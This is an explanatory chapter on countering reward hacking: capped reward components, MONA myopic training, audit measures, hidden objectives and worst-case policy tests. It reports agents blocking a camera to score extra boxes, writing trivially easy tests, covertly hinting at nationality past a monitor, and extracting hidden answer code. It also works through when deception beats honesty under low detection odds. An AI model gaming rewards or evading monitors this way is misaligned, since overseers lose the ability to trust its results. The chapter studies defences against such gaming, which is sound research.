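When a reward has several components, the designer can limit each one separately. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed capping each component at the point where a higher score no longer indicates better quality. Suppose a support agent earns reward for polite and detailed answers, and people find that answers improve until the detail score reaches 6 and then become padded. With a cap of 6, an answer that scores 9 for detail earns no more for that component than one that scores 6.

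The cap prevents overuse of something that is good in moderation, but it doesn't stop an answer from reaching 6 with invented details. The designer also needs human ratings over a range of scores to find each cap, and the right cap for one component may depend on the others. If the politeness model scores long answers higher, it will still push the agent towards padding even when the detail score is capped. A hard limit would work better there, because its multiplier penalises further detail.

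### Shorter horizons

Some exploits take several steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address these by making the agent short-sighted. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent's own later rewards don't count. It therefore gains nothing by preparing an exploit unless the overseer approves of the preparation. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the exploit, only to see no good reason for the step.

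Approval resembles the bonus in Marklund and colleagues' example, where an agent stayed on a stepping stone forever to collect reward for being there. But a MONA agent compares staying with moving on and takes the step the overseer rates higher, rather than adding up approval over time.

The simplest of the three test environments is Camera Dropbox, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The run ends when a camera records a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view and push in a second box. If the intended run takes 5 steps and the exploit takes 15, they score 0.95 and 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning finds the exploit. A fully short-sighted agent did not find it, but the exploit returned when the agent optimised over more steps. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the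 task at all, although some horizons still gave good results without the exploit.

In the second environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA version earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

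The third environment used loan applications, and its data was built so that nationality always predicted the right decision while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalising any mention of it, and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the stated nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate, but did not have that effect on the MONA version.

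In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hinted at it instead. Ordinary training clearly taught the model to pass on the information covertly, but the monitor's penalty may not be why it was covert.

MONA doesn't block exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably.

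Approval must also be based on prediction, not on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the outcome as approval. The hints came back because they led the frozen copy to better-scoring decisions, so this easy way to automate the overseer doesn't work.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. They developed MONA for far more capable future systems and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

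A practical overseer would probably be a trained model, and there is little evidence on how well that works. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with trained classifiers. The first two rows below come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third comes from Heath's best run.

| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
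| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, trained approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row gives little evidence about safety, since an agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to exploit it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, mostly with one random seed, compared with about a million steps in the original work. Longer training could bring back either the ability or the exploit.

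### Audit measures

The held-back tests in the programming task are an audit measure, which the designer calculates but leaves out of the objective. An audit exposes gaming rather than preventing it. If the agent's score rises while the audit result falls, the designer can stop training or return to an earlier version. The loan experiment used another kind of audit, which changed one fact that should make no difference and checked whether the decisions changed.

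An audit helps only if its errors differ from those of the objective. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of human comparisons. They used one to train a language model and the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap may understate the gaming, because both reward models were pretrained on the same data.

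Choosing an independent auditor is hard when no program can check the answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out auditors from different model families. The auditors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, when one auditor ranked an answer higher, the other was slightly more likely to rank it lower, and their scores don't show which auditor to trust.

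Proving a limit on gaming takes far more data than detecting gaming. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that combines two auditors with independent errors, but when applied to 80 pairs of mathematics answers, the guaranteed limit was no better than the full range of the scale. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

An audit also becomes less reliable when a designer uses it to select agents. Suppose a designer trains 100 equally good agents and keeps the one with the best audit result. If the audit's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, that agent's result will be about 2.5 too high on average. Selecting agents by their audit results has much the same effect as putting the audit into the objective. A fresh audit of the chosen agent would remove this bias.

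### Hiding the objective from the agent

*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes hiding part of the objective from the agent. This "oblivious" agent maximises h − k, where h is a hidden score and k measures how much the agent knows about h. A sealed module, which the agent can't inspect or change, calculates h for any state the agent is considering. The agent forgets the score of the option it chooses, and it can't deliberately delete anything from its memory.

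If the designers catch the agent misbehaving, they will tell it what it did wrong, which gives it information about h and raises k. Garcia argues that a capable agent would avoid this by working out what the designers want and doing it. Suppose an exploit has h = 10, an honest plan has h = 4, and a correction raises k by 8. If the designers are sure to notice the exploit, it is worth only 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than the honest plan's 4, so the agent stays honest.

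If they notice with probability p, the exploit is worth 10 − 8p, so the agent does better by using it whenever p is below 0.75. Garcia replies that the designer can always make k large enough, unless the agent is certain to escape notice. But the designer has to set k in advance, and it must exceed 600 if the agent has a 1% chance of being caught, and 60,000 if the chance is 0.01%. An agent that is better at deception therefore needs a larger k, which counts against Garcia's claim that alignment becomes more likely as the agent's intelligence grows.

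Hiding h is also unlikely to work for long. The agent can remember which options it considered and which it chose, and each choice shows that the chosen option scored higher than the others. Developers train reward models on this kind of comparison. Garcia accepts that the agent could work out h from its past actions but argues that it wouldn't want to, because knowing h would permanently lower its score.

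The protection then comes from the penalty k rather than from secrecy, and k can be gamed like any other penalty. Someone has to measure what the agent knows, and the agent could store its knowledge somewhere the measurement doesn't cover, such as in a helper program. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on h may be unable to avoid learning about h, because the training shapes its network according to h. Secrecy in software is also unreliable. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out an expected answer.

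Garcia concedes that an oblivious agent might try to change what its designers want, and is unsure whether the design could work for language models. The paper includes no experiments because Garcia thinks no agent yet understands people well enough to test the idea.

### Rejecting policies by their worst outcomes

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes ruling out dangerous policies before comparing the rest by average reward. A program simulates each policy many times under varied conditions to estimate the share of runs that break a rule and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. A policy is admissible only if both are within limits set by the responsible institution. The agent uses the admissible policy with the highest average reward. If no policy is admissible, it refers the decision to a human or does nothing.

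Both limits are hard, so no amount of reward can make up for exceeding either one, as it could with a weighted penalty. Unlike strict priority for conduct, the test still lets reward decide between two policies that are safe enough.

CVaR also detects some risks that a limit on the average allows. The plan described earlier, with a penalty of 200 in one run out of a hundred, has an average penalty of exactly 2, so it meets a limit of 2. Over its worst 5% of runs, its average penalty is 40, compared with 2 for a policy that incurs a penalty of 2 in every run.

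Duffey's worked example compares an aggressive policy with a cautious one over 20 steps. At each step, conditions have a 2% chance of turning permanently bad. A run breaks the rule if its total reward is −40 or less.

| Policy | Average reward | Runs that break the rule | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Cautious | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The test rejects the aggressive policy, but simply comparing average rewards would reject it too, so the example doesn't show that the test changes any decision. Duffey describes a second case where the test does change the decision, but gives no figures for it.

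The example is more useful for showing how the outcome model can mislead. The cautious policy breaks the rule only if conditions turn bad at the first step, and the aggressive policy breaks it if they turn bad within the first four. If the real chance is 4% a step instead of 2%, the violation rates are 4% and about 15%. A designer who assumes 2% and sets a violation limit of 3% would therefore approve the cautious policy even though it exceeds the limit. The 200,000 simulated runs give a narrow confidence interval for its violation rate, from 1.97% to 2.09%, but this interval accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the outcome model.

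Duffey asks designers to state their assumptions, check that the simulator reproduces known failures, and see how the results change with its settings. These checks could reveal that the 2% figure matters, but they would not reveal a kind of failure that nobody included.

Searching for policies that pass the test makes it more likely that a flawed one will pass. In Duffey's design, when a policy fails the test, another part of the system proposes alternatives. If each of 20 flawed alternatives has an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The designer can reduce this risk by retesting the chosen policy in a simulator that wasn't used to choose it, provided that the second simulator doesn't leave out the same failures.
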